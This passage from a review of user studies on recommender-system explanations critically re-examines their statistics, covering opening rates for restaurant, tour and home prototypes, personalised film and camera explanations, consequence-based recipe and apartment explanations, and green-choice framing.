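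That last comment shows why lower confidence isn't always bad, since a user who notices that a recommender chose songs for crude reasons ought to trust it less. The experiment measured how confident people felt about their playlists, but not whether they still enjoyed them a week later, so it cannot show which group judged the songs better.

Participants also played fewer songs per minute when they had explanations. They may have used the charts to rule songs out without listening, or they may have spent the time reading the charts. Nine participants complained about poor recommendations when using the version without explanations, and three did when using the version with them, although both versions used the same source of recommendations. Some of the nine couldn't tell which slider was causing the problem.

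### How well researchers know who benefits

Other research offers only limited support for tailoring explanations to personality. *Whom do Explanations Serve?* (Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 124 papers containing 158 user studies of explanations in recommender systems. Only 31 of the papers tested whether the effects of explanations differed with users' characteristics, and somewhat under half of their 165 results showed a difference.

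For need for cognition, only 2 of 17 results did. Twelve of the 17 came from just two papers, so they are weaker evidence than 17 independent results would be. The review has no separate category for confidence in one's own choice, so it doesn't directly contradict the music experiment. But it gives designers little reason to expect that need for cognition will change how much an explanation increases trust or helps someone decide.

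The evidence on other characteristics is just as thin. No effect of any one characteristic was examined in more than five studies, and most were examined in only one or two. Only one of the 124 papers repeated an earlier study. The repeat study, with participants in India, found that extroversion influenced how persuasive explanations were, which the original had not found. The difference could reflect culture, the different gender balance of the two samples, or chance. Tran and colleagues later compared users by gender and nationality in a study of restaurants, tours and rented homes, and found no variation in their needs, according to Okoso and colleagues.

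Wardatzky and colleagues describe the typical study participant as an educated person in their twenties or thirties who lives in the United States and often uses recommenders. People less familiar with recommenders may need explanations more or find them harder to follow, but they seldom take part in the studies.

The experiments also covered a narrow range of choices. Most involved little risk for someone who followed a recommendation without understanding it, and the most common subjects were places to visit, shopping, films and music. Researchers choose these subjects for good practical reasons, because they have ready-made datasets and many experienced users. But as a result, much of what researchers know about explanations comes from situations in which people can safely ignore the explanations.

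## Restaurants, tours and rented homes: do people open explanations more when the choice matters more?

Few experiments on explanations involve a high-stakes choice. Tran and colleagues included one, renting a home, when they built prototype recommenders for restaurants, tours and rented homes and compared how often people opened the explanation in each. People opened explanations about equally often in all three, though slightly less often for homes. At least one later paper nevertheless cites the results as evidence that people focus more on explanations when a choice matters more.

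### Three prototypes and an optional button

The researchers emailed links to students and staff at a technical university in Graz, Austria, and at two institutions in Vietnam, one of which teaches hospitality and tourism. Over two months, 581 people took part, and the researchers kept the answers of 553. Each person used one of nine versions, which each combined one prototype with one kind of explanation (item-based, feature-based or knowledge-based). About 60 people used each version.

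The three prototypes represented low, average and high involvement. The first was for choosing a restaurant for lunch or dinner, and the second was for planning a short, cheap trip to China, India, Japan or Thailand. In the third, participants imagined that they were moving to a city to study or work and needed a shared room or a flat for the next couple of years.

Participants first chose a cuisine, a destination and type of tour, or a type of home. Those in the item-based and feature-based groups then picked at least five items they liked from a list, while those in the knowledge-based groups stated requirements such as price and food quality. The system then recommended one item, which participants rated from 1 ("do not like at all") to 5 ("really like"). A "See further information" link gave more details about the item, and a "Why this restaurant?" button, or the equivalent for a tour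 or home, opened the explanation.

Pressing the button to open the explanation was optional. People who pressed it then rated the explanation. Those who didn't chose their reasons from a list of six or wrote their own.

### How often people opened the explanation

The table shows the share of people who opened the explanation in each of the nine versions.

| Kind of explanation | Restaurants | Tours | Homes |
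|---|---|---|---|
| Item-based | 62% | 57% | 62% |
| Feature-based | 69% | 71% | 56% |
| Knowledge-based | 62% | 56% | 58% |
| Average of the three | 64% | 62% | 59% |

The averages fall slightly from left to right, though they should rise if higher stakes made people open explanations more. The fall is small enough to be chance. Tran and colleagues used a chi-square test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if the type of choice had no effect. The result was 0.847 (p = 0.655), so gaps at least this large would appear about two times in three under that assumption.

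The reported Cramér's V, which measures the strength of an association from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), is 0.034. A chi-square of 0.847 among 553 people gives 0.039, but both values are close to zero.

A non-significant result can mean that there is no difference or that the experiment was too small to find one, and a rough confidence interval helps to tell which. The published percentages fit groups of about 186 people for restaurants, 184 for tours and 179 for homes. For example, 68.852% is 42 people out of 61. If these sizes are right, 119 of 186 people opened the explanation for a restaurant and 105 of 179 for a home, a difference of about 5 percentage points.

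The opening rate was about 5 points lower for homes than for restaurants. The standard error of this difference is √(0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 186 + 0.59 × 0.41 ÷ 179), or about 5 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 points lower to 5 points higher (a 95% interval).

This rules out a large increase in the opening rate, such as from 64% for a lunch to 80% for a two-year tenancy, at least for these participants and prototypes. The rate had plenty of room to rise, since more than a third of people left the restaurant explanation closed. The interval doesn't rule out a small increase, and an experiment of this size could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more.

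All these rates are far above the 9.8% in the Blendle news experiment. Participants using the prototypes had one recommendation in front of them, a clearly labelled button and little else to do. The students were also earning bonus points for a course.

Some participants may also have opened explanations out of the "why-not mentality" that Deters and colleagues describe, since doing so took only one click. If many pressed the button just to see what the prototype would do, their clicks would have raised the rates for all three kinds of choice and made any effect of the stakes harder to see.

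### Dissatisfied tenants and satisfied diners

Tran and colleagues instead drew their main conclusion from comparing people who liked the recommended item with people who didn't. The next table shows how often people opened the explanation at each rating.

| Rating of the recommended item | Restaurants | Tours | Homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (do not like at all) | 44% | 42% | 67% |
| 2 | 53% | 50% | 79% |
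| 3 | 58% | 46% | 45% |
| 4 | 68% | 68% | 60% |
| 5 (really like) | 64% | 60% | 61% |

For rented homes, people who gave one of the two lowest ratings opened the explanation more often than people who gave one of the two highest. For restaurants and tours, people who gave the higher ratings tended to open it more often.

The researchers suggest that a poor recommendation troubles people more when the decision is important, so they want to know why an option was recommended to avoid a bad choice. People want to choose a restaurant or a short tour quickly. They may check the explanation for an option they already like, but see no point in spending more time on one they will reject.

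As further support, Tran and colleagues report that people who left the explanation closed in the homes prototype most often said it was because they were satisfied with the recommendation. A third of them, about 25 people, gave this reason. This fits Tran and colleagues' account, but it would be stronger evidence if they had compared it with the answers for restaurants and tours. Most people who liked their recommended home still opened the explanation.

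The opening rates for homes also don't fall steadily as satisfaction rises. The lowest rate was among people who gave a middling rating of 3. If dissatisfaction made people open the explanation, people with mixed feelings should open it at least as often as delighted people.

### Whether the pattern is more than chance

The percentages at the lowest ratings are probably based on very few people. Each is an unweighted average of three figures, one for each kind of explanation, so a group of three people counts as much as a group of thirty. The published results don't give the group sizes, but the 67% for homes rated 1 (67.222% before rounding) is exactly the average if two of three, three of four and three of five people opened the explanation. Larger groups could also produce this figure. But if it is based on eight people out of 12, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39%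 to 86%.

With groups this small, the choice of whom to exclude can also affect the results. Tran and colleagues removed 28 people who had not finished or whose answers seemed inconsistent. They give the example of someone who rated the item 1 or 2, left the explanation closed and then said they were satisfied with the recommendation.

Only people who had left the explanation closed had to give a reason, so removing someone like this always raises the opening rate among dissatisfied users. Adding two such people to a group in which eight out of 12 opened the explanation would lower its rate from 67% to 57%. But the same rule applied to restaurants and tours, so it would explain the contrast with homes only if it removed more people from the homes group.

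The researchers tested the pattern in two ways, and neither gave a significant result. First, they calculated the correlation between people's ratings and whether they opened the explanation, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation was 0.052 for restaurants (p = 0.64), 0.037 for tours (p = 0.775) and 0.063 for homes (p = 0.606).

All three correlations have the same sign, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that people behave in opposite ways. If a positive correlation means that satisfied people opened more explanations, the result for homes goes against the main finding. If the researchers coded the answers in reverse, the results for restaurants and tours go against it. A positive correlation for homes could still fit the table if very few people gave a 1 or 2, because the low opening rate at 3 would then outweigh the high rates below it. But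 the pattern among dissatisfied tenants would then be based on only a few people.

These p-values also don't match the number of participants. The p-value of a correlation depends only on the correlation (r) and the number of people (n), through the statistic r√(n − 2) ÷ √(1 − r²). For homes, a p-value of 0.606 corresponds to a statistic of about 0.52, which a correlation of 0.063 would produce with about 69 people. The same calculation gives about 83 people for restaurants and 62 for tours, but each prototype had around 180 users.

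The tests may have left out more than half of the participants, or the published figures may contain an error. If the correlations are right for the full groups, the p-values should be about 0.48, 0.62 and 0.40, which are still far from significant. If the tests did leave people out, the correlations for all participants could be different.

The second approach was a chi-square test for each type of choice, comparing how many people opened the explanation at each rating. The test doesn't assume that opening rises or falls steadily with satisfaction, so it could have detected the uneven pattern for homes. The p-values were 0.463 for restaurants, 0.138 for tours and 0.348 for homes.

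Tran and colleagues report only separate tests of the link between satisfaction and opening explanations for each prototype. They don't report a test of whether that link differs between the prototypes, so even one significant result would not have shown that tenants and diners behave differently.

The tendency among diners may also have another cause. The rating scale and the explanation were on the same page, so some people may have read the explanation before settling on a rating. If it made the restaurant seem more attractive, they would have rated it higher. Many designers of explanations hope for this persuasive effect, and it would produce the same figures as a habit of checking explanations only for appealing restaurants.

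Tran and colleagues suggest that developers could use these tendencies to infer users' satisfaction from how they interact with explanations. But even if the pattern for homes is real, a developer would learn very little from a click. Suppose 20% of users dislike the home they are shown, and 75% of them open the explanation, compared with 60% of everyone else. Then 15% of all users dislike the home and open the explanation, while 48% open it but don't dislike the home. About 24% of those who open it therefore dislike the home, hardly more than the 20% among all users.

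### Why films don't fit the explanation

An earlier film study by the same research group, *Do Users Appreciate Explanations of Recommendations?*, found that people wanted an explanation when they were dissatisfied with the recommended film. Tran and colleagues later reported the same tendency for homes, yet they list films with songs and restaurants as low-involvement choices. The film result therefore conflicts with the idea that people making low-involvement choices, such as diners, ignore explanations for things they dislike.

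The suggestion that people want to decide quickly doesn't resolve this, because a viewer can reject a film as easily as a diner can a restaurant. A simpler possibility is that dissatisfaction makes people somewhat more interested in explanations whatever the stakes, and that the restaurant and tour results differ by chance. Something particular to restaurants could also be responsible, but one experiment with no significant result gives little reason to look for it.

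Interviews with 30 Facebook users offer some support for the simpler account. Participants in *To Explain Or Not To Explain* mostly wanted explanations for content that was unfamiliar or irrelevant to them, and some became more interested in the reasons when recommendations were boring or annoying. Seeing an irrelevant post has almost no consequences for a user, so high stakes can't be why participants wanted these explanations. Some participants also worried about how Facebook used their personal data, which could make them want an explanation even for a post they liked.

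Surprise may matter more than dissatisfaction. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) argues that non-experts who generally trust a system, such as a household robot, will usually ask for an explanation because it did something they didn't expect. A good explanation would then show why the system reached a different conclusion from theirs. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants recorded their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, and their attention to an explanation depended on how surprising it was. This is only indirect evidence about what makes people open explanations, because it concerns how closely they study one they can already see.

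Surprise and dissatisfaction often occur together, but people can feel one without the other. Someone who asks for a cheap flat far from the centre may dislike the one they are shown without being surprised by it. Someone who has only ever chosen Italian restaurants may be delighted by a Thai one but puzzled that the system suggested it. The ratings in the three prototypes measured how much people liked an item, so they can't separate surprise from dissatisfaction. A follow-up experiment could ask people how much they like a recommendation and how much they expected it, then test which answer better predicts whether they open the explanation.

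### Which explanations people preferred

Opening rates differed most for tours, where 71% of people opened the feature-based explanation and 56% or 57% opened the others. Tran and colleagues take this and a smaller difference for restaurants as a sign that feature-based explanations attracted more attention. They had expected people to prefer knowledge-based explanations for an important decision, and were surprised that item-based ones did best for homes.

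But the button had the same label in every version, and participants could see what kind of explanation it offered only after pressing it, so differences in opening rates can't show which kind they preferred. The steps before the button might have affected the rates, because some participants had chosen items from a list while others had stated requirements. Someone who has just asked for a two-bedroom flat near the centre can easily guess why the system suggested one. Chance is at least as likely a cause, since the gap of about 14 points in opening rates between feature-based and item-based explanations for tours has a margin of error of roughly 17 points.

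The ratings that people gave after reading an explanation are better evidence of what they liked. They rated how understandable it was, how much they liked its presentation and whether it made them more satisfied with the recommender. The researchers compared the three kinds of explanation on each of these measures for each prototype, making nine comparisons, and two were significant:

- For restaurants, item-based explanations did best on all three measures, and the difference in satisfaction with the recommender was significant.
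- For tours, people preferred feature-based explanations, and the difference in how understandable they were was significant.
- For homes, no difference was significant.

Even if the explanations were equally good, two or more of the nine comparisons would be significant about 7% of the time, assuming the comparisons are independent. The preferences are plausible, but confirming them would take another experiment.

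Each kind of explanation also had its own format, so it is unclear what people were responding to. The item-based explanation came with a bar chart of predicted ratings, the feature-based one with text and a picture of a similar item, and the knowledge-based one with a table comparing the person's requirements with the item's features. People who preferred the item-based explanation may have liked the chart more than the reasoning.

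Tran and colleagues suggest that diners liked the restaurant chart because they look for places that other people rate highly, such as the five best restaurants in a city. That would fit the success of Herlocker and colleagues' chart of other viewers' film ratings. However, the restaurant chart showed the system's predicted ratings for several places, not how many other customers had enjoyed each one, so diners may instead have liked comparing the options.

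The result for homes is hard to interpret because it showed no clear preference. People making an important choice might be equally happy with any sensible explanation. Or some might want to check the rent against their budget while others want a comparison with flats they already liked, and these preferences could cancel out in the average. The groups were also small, with only about 30 to 40 people opening each kind of explanation for homes.

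### Men and women, Austria and Vietnam

The researchers found no significant difference in how often men and women, or Vietnamese and European participants, opened explanations. Across 12 comparisons, including Vietnamese men with European men and Vietnamese women with European women, the lowest p-value was 0.222.

They conclude that the need for explanations is independent of gender and nationality, which goes further than the evidence allows. About 71% of the participants were Vietnamese, which left only around 50 European users per prototype, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

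Nationality did affect how people rated the recommendations. Vietnamese participants rated restaurants 4.0 out of 5 on average, and Europeans rated them 3.4. For homes, the averages were 4.0 and 3.0. Both differences were significant.

This is a rough check on the claim about dissatisfied tenants. Europeans liked their recommended homes much less, so they should have opened more explanations if dissatisfaction had a strong effect. But the association between nationality and opening was weak (Cramér's V of 0.027), which implies a gap in opening rates of only about three percentage points, in one direction or the other.

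The check is not decisive, because the effect of dissatisfaction could be too small to show up in this comparison. The two groups may also have used the rating scale differently. If Vietnamese participants tended to give higher ratings for the same degree of liking, a rating of 2 would indicate less liking from them than from European participants, and the people counted as dissatisfied would be disproportionately European.

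### Invented flats and imagined moves

All the restaurants, tours and homes were fictional. Tran and colleagues considered using real data, but the available collections were unsuitable (Inside Airbnb, for example, covers short stays) or raised copyright problems. They therefore made one item for every combination of features. Four cuisines, five price levels and five levels of food quality gave 100 restaurants, and three distances from the centre, three price ranges and three sizes gave 27 private flats.

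This meant that the knowledge-based system could always find an item that met every requirement, such as a two-bedroom flat within a kilometre of the centre for €700 to €900 a month. The explanation only confirmed that the item matched the request. People looking for a home in a real city usually have to compromise, and an explanation is more useful when it shows that a flat is cheap and central but has only one bedroom. People may want explanations for homes more when they have to decide which requirement to give up.

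The item-based recommendations used random ratings. For each feature of each item, the researchers had a random 30% to 70% of imaginary users like it and the rest dislike it. When participants read that a tour was similar to ones they had chosen, the similarity came from these ratings, not from what real travellers had enjoyed. Participants who noticed that the tours had little in common may have thought less of the recommendation or the explanation.

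The larger problem for the question of stakes is that no participant was going to move into the recommended flat. Participants who disliked it could close the page and lose nothing, as they could with a restaurant. About 94% of them were students, most aged 18 to 25. Renting a room is a realistic decision for many people that age, but a student who already has somewhere to live has little reason to care about an imaginary flat.

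The researchers also didn't measure how involved each participant felt. The similar opening rates may therefore mean that involvement has little effect on whether people open explanations, or that participants took an imagined choice of home no more seriously than an imagined choice of restaurant. A few questions about how much participants cared would have helped to tell these apart. Comparing how often they clicked "See further information" would also have helped, because people who took the choice of a home more seriously should have looked at more of its details.

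Tran and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They note that buying a home would be a clearer example of high involvement than renting one, and they planned further studies of such decisions. A purchase would raise the stakes, but participants would still be imagining it unless the researchers recruited people who were actually looking for a home.

### How later papers cite the study

Two papers from 2024 report the findings without mentioning that they were not statistically significant. In their study of tone, Okoso and colleagues write that people tended to read explanations when they were dissatisfied in domains requiring significant decisions, and when they were satisfied in more casual ones. The percentages did differ in that direction, but a reader would take the statement as an established result.

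Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *ADESSE*, depart further from the findings by writing that explanations get more attention in high-involvement choices, such as buying a car, than in lower-involvement ones, such as choosing a film. The experiment included neither cars nor films. It also found no overall increase in attention for the weightiest choice, and the opening rate for homes was the lowest of the three.

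The original paper's wording helps explain this mistake. Tran and colleagues write in their abstract that people in high-involvement domains tend to look at explanations when they are not satisfied with the recommended items. Without the condition about satisfaction, this becomes the claim that people look at explanations more when the choice is important.

The abstract later reports "insufficient evidence" of a correlation between the type of item and the need for explanations. But the next sentence says that this need varies across item types in the descriptive statistics, and the paper's summary of its main finding presents the contrast between homes and both restaurants and tours as a fact. Descriptive statistics almost always vary a little between groups, even when the groups don't really differ.

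The citation makes little difference to Schleibaum and colleagues' work, which tests explanations of advice in a taxi-driving game and mentions the earlier study only as background. It matters more for designers who might rely on the claim when deciding where to put their effort. Designers of a property site may hide explanations behind a button because they expect users to seek them out for a choice as important as moving home, but about four in ten people in this experiment never pressed the button.

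## Cameras, recipes and homes: do explanations help people judge an item?

People opened explanations for rented homes about as often as those for restaurants. Researchers can test whether an explanation helps people choose well by asking them to judge an item twice, first from the explanation and again when they know more. The few studies that have done this suggest that people don't always prefer the explanations that help them judge accurately.

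### Comparing a first impression with a later one

Tintarev and Masthoff used a measure of effectiveness that Bilgic and Mooney had proposed in 2005 for book recommendations. A user reads the explanation and rates the item, then tries the item and rates it again. The error is the first rating minus the second:

error = Rating 1 − Rating 2

A positive error means that the user overestimated the item, and a negative error means that they underestimated it. Suppose a viewer rates four films on a seven-point scale:

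| Film | Rating after the explanation | Rating after watching | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | +3 |
| B | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| C | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | −1 |

The viewer misjudged every film, two of them by three points, yet the average error is zero, as it would be if the explanations had worked perfectly, because the positive and negative errors cancel out. Ignoring the plus and minus signs shows how far off the viewer was on average: (3 + 3 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 2 points. The signed average is still useful for showing whether people tend to overestimate or underestimate.

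Bilgic and Mooney also checked the correlation between the two sets of ratings to address this problem. In the example it is −0.87, because the viewer most enjoyed the films that had sounded less appealing. But correlation can also mislead, since it would be a perfect 1 if the viewer had rated every film exactly two points too high.

Because trying an item is often impractical, Bilgic and Mooney had participants read online reviews of the books instead. The second rating therefore shows what people think after reading more about an item, which may differ from what they would think after using it.

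### Personalised explanations of films and cameras

Tintarev and Masthoff ran four experiments with university staff and students, three on films and one on digital cameras. Participants first stated their preferences, such as favourite actors or the camera features they cared about. The researchers then showed them randomly chosen items, so that participants would judge poor matches as well as good ones.

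Each participant saw one of three kinds of explanation. The simplest gave no features. For films, it said whether the film was on a list of the best films on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), and for cameras it showed a bar chart of customer ratings. The second kind listed features regardless of the participant's preferences. For cameras, the features were always the price, brand and type. The third kind was personalised. It described the features the participant had rated most important, and for films it also related the genre to their tastes.

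The researchers expected personalised explanations to be the most effective and the most satisfying. The table compares them with the non-personalised explanations that listed features. Participants rated the items and the explanations from 1 to 7, and the errors are absolute values.

| Experiment | People | Average error, not personalised | Average error, personalised | Rating of explanation, not personalised | Rating of explanation, personalised |
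|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, then reviews | 46 | 1.14 | 1.40 | 2.50 | 3.09 |
| Films, then reviews (revised) | 33 | 0.96 | 1.33 | 2.72 | 3.31 |
| Cameras, then reviews | 47 | 1.14 | 1.88 | 2.38 | 3.27 |
| Short films, then watching them | 48 | 1.78 | 1.69 | 3.51 | 3.21 |

In the first three experiments, people rated personalised explanations higher but judged the items less accurately after reading them. The accuracy difference was significant only for cameras, and the ratings difference was significant for cameras and in the first film experiment. Tintarev and Masthoff conclude that personalisation was "in most cases clearly detrimental to effectiveness", which is too strong for one significant result out of four.

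After reading reviews, people in the personalised group rated the cameras 4.95 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.77. Someone who ignored the explanations and gave every camera a 5 would have had an average error of at most about 1.8, slightly less than the 1.88 of people who read them. This comparison shows that the personalised explanations did little to help people tell the cameras apart, although nobody could have known in advance that 5 was a good guess.

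People may not know which facts would help them judge a camera. Someone who cares most about zoom learns a lot about it but may not learn whether the camera is a compact or a professional model. Before the experiment, 11 university staff and photography club members rated type, brand and price as the most important features overall. Participants choosing for themselves gave this combination only 8% of their votes.

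Personalised explanations made people more willing to give an opinion. Participants could decline to rate a camera. They declined 17% of the time when the explanation listed the standard features, but less than 2% of the time when it was personalised. The average errors leave out these refusals, which makes the standard explanations look more helpful than they were, because people who couldn't form an opinion weren't counted as wrong.

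The size of this distortion depends on how large an error each refusal counts as. If each counted as three points, the largest possible error for a guess in the middle of the scale, the average errors would be about 1.5 for standard explanations and 1.9 for personalised ones. If each counted as six points, the largest error possible, both averages would be about 1.95. So the standard explanations probably did help people judge more accurately, but only if having no opinion is better than having a badly mistaken one.

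The reviews were also a doubtful standard of accuracy. Of the 370 customer ratings for the cameras, 326 were good, and participants in all three groups raised their own ratings by about a point after reading the reviews. In the study, this increase counts as evidence that participants had underestimated the cameras, but some of the cameras may have been no better than participants first thought.

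The bar chart didn't make people overestimate cameras, although Tintarev and Masthoff had expected it to because Bilgic and Mooney had found this effect likely when a chart showed mostly positive ratings. Apparently, this was because some people distrusted the figures. One participant objected that "everybody cannot possibly rate this good", and others complained that there were too few ratings. Participants took a chart more seriously when it included some dissenting ratings.

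### Watching the films

In the fourth experiment, participants watched up to three short films, including Wallace and Gromit cartoons and a Mr Bean sketch. This removed the problem with reviews but showed a problem with the error measure. The IMDb explanation, which said only whether a film was among the top 50 short films, now had the lowest average error, at 1.09. It was also the explanation people liked least, and after reading it they declined to rate the film 29% of the time.

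Its error was probably low because many people played safe and gave the film a 4, the middle of the scale. A 4 can be wrong by at most three points, while a 1 or a 7 can be wrong by six. An explanation that leaves everyone unsure can therefore seem more effective than one that leads people to definite opinions. Tintarev and Masthoff recommend publishing the spread of ratings alongside the average error to reveal such cases.

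This experiment also shows how an average can hide large errors. When explanations listed features without personalisation, participants overestimated some films and underestimated others by similar amounts, so the signed average error was almost zero (−0.08), even though the average error ignoring signs was 1.78.

Personalisation brought no benefit here, even in satisfaction. Many participants had said that actors mattered to them, but the actors in short films were mostly unknown. For cartoons, the explanation named the voice actor, although the character's name, such as Bugs Bunny, would have been more informative.

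Explanations still helped participants form an opinion. They declined to rate a film 36% of the time when they knew only its title, but 16% of the time after reading an explanation. This drop doesn't show that the new opinions were accurate.

How well people can judge an item before trying it also depends on the kind of item. In *Impact of Item Consumption on Assessment of Recommendations in User Studies* (Loepp, Donkers and colleagues, 2018), 21 people rated recommended songs before and after listening, and another 21 rated short films before and after watching. They based their first ratings on ordinary descriptions, such as an album cover or a newspaper's summary of a film. Song ratings rose by 0.59 points on a five-point scale after people listened. Film ratings hardly changed on average, and several participants said the descriptions had given them a good idea of what to expect.

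But when these viewers could choose again among the three films, 62% picked a different one. If they had picked at random, 67% would have switched. Some may have switched because they thought they would have to watch the film again, so the descriptions were probably more useful than this comparison implies. Still, stable average ratings are weak evidence that people chose well the first time.

### Explaining what will follow from a choice

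In *Concentrating on the Impact*, Lubos, Tran and colleagues (2023) compared a trivial choice with a weighty one under the same conditions, which none of the experiments above did. They used recipes and apartments, which they classed as low and high involvement respectively. They tested consequence-based explanations, which describe how choosing an item would affect the user. For example, such an explanation of *Toy Story* might say that the film will entertain the whole family and teach the children about friendship.

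The researchers wrote these explanations in two ways. Motivating explanations described a benefit, such as a meal that will "support you in losing weight". Avoiding explanations described a harm that the item would not cause, such as a meal that will "not interfere with your aim of losing weight". Both could also mention drawbacks, for example that the children would have to share bedrooms. A third group of participants read a plain explanation based on the item's features.

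Of the 114 participants, 63 received a recipe to cook that day and 51 an apartment to live in for the next few years. They first saw only the explanation and rated how likely they were to choose the item, from 1 to 5. They then saw a full description and rated it again, without being told it was the same item. The table gives the average difference, where a positive number means the explanation made the item seem better than the full description did.

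| Explanation | Apartments | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Motivating | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Avoiding | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| Plain features | +0.2 | −0.6 |

The differences are small, and each average comes from only about 17 to 21 people. Motivating explanations may have led people to overestimate apartments slightly, an effect Lubos and colleagues compare to advertising. They also write that people underestimated recipes particularly when the explanation mentioned avoided harms. Naming a harm, even one that the meal avoids, may make the meal less appetising, but their own figures show a larger underestimate with plain features.

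Lubos and colleagues describe all the explanations as effective because the average errors are close to zero. Such averages can hide large errors, as with Tintarev and Masthoff's short films, and Lubos and colleagues don't report the average absolute error. Their breakdown by gender suggests that some errors cancelled out or were diluted. For recipes, the average error was −0.3 overall, but −1.2 for women and zero for men. Only about a quarter of the study's participants were women, so the figure for women comes from perhaps 16 people. Even so, an average error of more than a point on a five-point scale is not good evidence that an explanation is effective.

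People did seem to like reading about consequences. For apartments, average satisfaction was 3.8 out of 5 with either kind of consequence-based explanation and 3.5 with plain features. People also tended to decide faster with consequence-based explanations, even though these were longer, but the difference was significant only for motivating explanations of recipes.

People took an average of 144 seconds to decide about an apartment and 139 seconds to decide about a recipe, which is not a significant difference. If high involvement in weightier choices makes people study explanations more closely, we might expect them to spend longer choosing a home for several years than choosing a dinner. However, as in the earlier experiment with rented homes, participants were not going to live in the apartments, which were invented.

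Participants rated an apartment's monthly cost above every other consequence, including distance to the centre and number of bedrooms. For recipes, preparation time mattered more to them than type of cuisine. An explanation that starts with an apartment's monthly cost may therefore be more useful than one that covers every feature equally, though the study didn't test whether this would make people's judgements more accurate.

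### When a mistake costs more

The error measure counts an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size as equally bad, but people don't see them that way. In an earlier study, *Over- and Underestimation in Different Product Domains* (2008), Tintarev and Masthoff asked people how helpful they would find a recommender that misjudged different products. The products varied in price and in how objectively people could judge them. Light bulbs, for example, are cheap and easy to judge objectively, while holidays are expensive and a matter of taste.

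People considered overestimating a product worse than underestimating it, and they judged overestimation more harshly for expensive products than for cheap ones. This makes sense for a purchase, because someone who overestimates a camera pays for it and has to keep it, while someone who underestimates it can buy another good one. Chen and Wang, in *Explaining Recommendations Based on Feature Sentiments in Product Reviews*, likewise assume that buyers of cameras and laptops usually try to avoid financial risk.

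Participants gave opinions about how helpful a recommender would seem, and these opinions don't always match the consequences of a mistake. They thought an error was most harmful when both ratings were low, such as a change from 1 to 3 on a five-point scale. Most people wouldn't choose the item at either rating, so this error would rarely affect their choice. An error from 2 to 4 could easily change a decision, but participants judged it less harshly. They may have been reacting to the item's poor quality as well as the size of the mistake.

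How much harm a mistake does also depends on what people can check before they commit, so a high price doesn't settle which error designers should worry about most. Someone who overestimates a flat from an explanation will often discover this at a viewing and lose only an afternoon, but someone who underestimates it never arranges the viewing and so never finds out. Where good flats are scarce, an explanation that undersells them could do more harm than one that oversells them. Someone who books a non-refundable hotel, however, discovers an overestimate only on arrival.

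There is some evidence that people find explanations less helpful when a mistake would be expensive. In a separate 2019 paper by Millecamp, Naveed and colleagues, also called *To Explain Or Not To Explain*, 144 people used mock-up recommenders for cameras and 147 used similar ones for music. Each person tried a version without explanations and a version with one of three kinds of explanation. For cameras, people felt better supported in their decision and more satisfied with their choice when they saw no explanation than when they saw one comparing each camera's features with their preferences. For music, one kind of explanation made people feel better supported.

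Millecamp and colleagues suggest that the high cost of a bad camera made people rely on their own judgement, or that more of the participants were novices. In earlier research, novices had seemed to benefit from a recommender that showed everyone the most popular items. The researchers acknowledge that their experiment can't separate these causes. The differences from the version without explanations were also small, at most 0.23 points on a five-point scale. Four of the 18 comparisons were significant, but none would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. Participants worked from an imaginary buyer's preferences, and no one measured whether they had picked the camera that suited that buyer best.

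### Asking people whether an explanation helped

Most newer studies still ask people how effective an explanation seems. *Display Content, Display Methods and Evaluation Methods of the HCI* (2025), a survey of research on explained recommendations, found that most studies evaluate users' perceptions. A typical question about effectiveness is whether the explanation helps someone judge how much they will like a film. *From latent factors to language* (2025) improves on many designs by including a group that saw no explanation, but it also measures effectiveness by asking people whether they feel able to make an informed decision.

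Answers to such questions may partly reflect how pleasant an explanation is to read. In *Tell Me the Good Stuff* (2025), participants rated film explanations that mentioned only good points higher for satisfaction, trust, transparency and even effectiveness than those that also mentioned bad points. Some of the bad points may have been irrelevant to them, but an explanation that leaves out every flaw is unlikely to be the best guide to whether someone will enjoy a film. In Tintarev and Masthoff's camera experiment, the group that rated its explanations highest also had the largest average error.

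False explanations would be a sharper test of whether explanations help people judge an item. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) notes that explanations can persuade people even when they are not factual, and deliberately includes some that contain nothing true about the user's preferences or how the system works. But it again measures outcomes with ratings, including how likely people say they are to follow the recommendation. A high rating on that question could mean that a false explanation persuaded people. Some designers also persuade on purpose. Halimeh and colleagues, for example, word explanations to encourage greener choices.

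One older measure comes closer to measuring the quality of a choice and would suit expensive products. Tintarev and Masthoff describe a 2007 study in which Chen and Pu had people use a recommender until they found the item they would buy, then showed them the whole catalogue and let them change their minds. The fewer people switched, the better the system had helped them. Researchers could do this with flats or cameras without anyone buying one. But the measure records only whether people switched, so giving up a good flat for a slightly better one counts the same as giving up a terrible one.

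## Coffee and hotels: does the same explanation work differently when more is at stake?

An explanation can be worded to influence what people choose as well as to inform them. One theory of persuasion predicts that people rely on quick cues when involvement is low and weigh arguments more carefully when it is high, so the same wording might affect a hotel booking and a coffee purchase differently. Halimeh and colleagues tested this in two randomised studies of explanations meant to encourage greener choices. In one, 262 people chose an instant coffee, and in the other, 267 people chose a hotel in Vienna.

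### Four versions of an explanation

Participants first picked the features they wanted, such as a dark roast or a hotel pool, and ranked them by importance. A recommender then found four items that all matched the same top-ranked features. Two of the four also had an environmental credential, either eco-friendly packaging (coffee) or an official certificate (hotels), so participants could choose a greener item without giving up any of those features. Participants chose the item they found most appealing and would consider buying or booking in real life, without knowing that the study was about sustainability.

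A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote a two-sentence explanation for every item. The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of four versions. All four described how the items matched the participant's preferences, and three also mentioned the credential of the two greener items. The following examples are for coffee:

- **Preferences only:** "this item lines up perfectly with every preference you've shared."
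- **Plain disclosure:** "This item is also recommended because it uses post-consumer recycled packaging."
- **Positive framing**, which describes a benefit of the credential: "By choosing this item, you also help reduce landfill waste".
- **Social norm**, which describes what other people choose: customers "have also widely chosen this product for its recyclable packaging".

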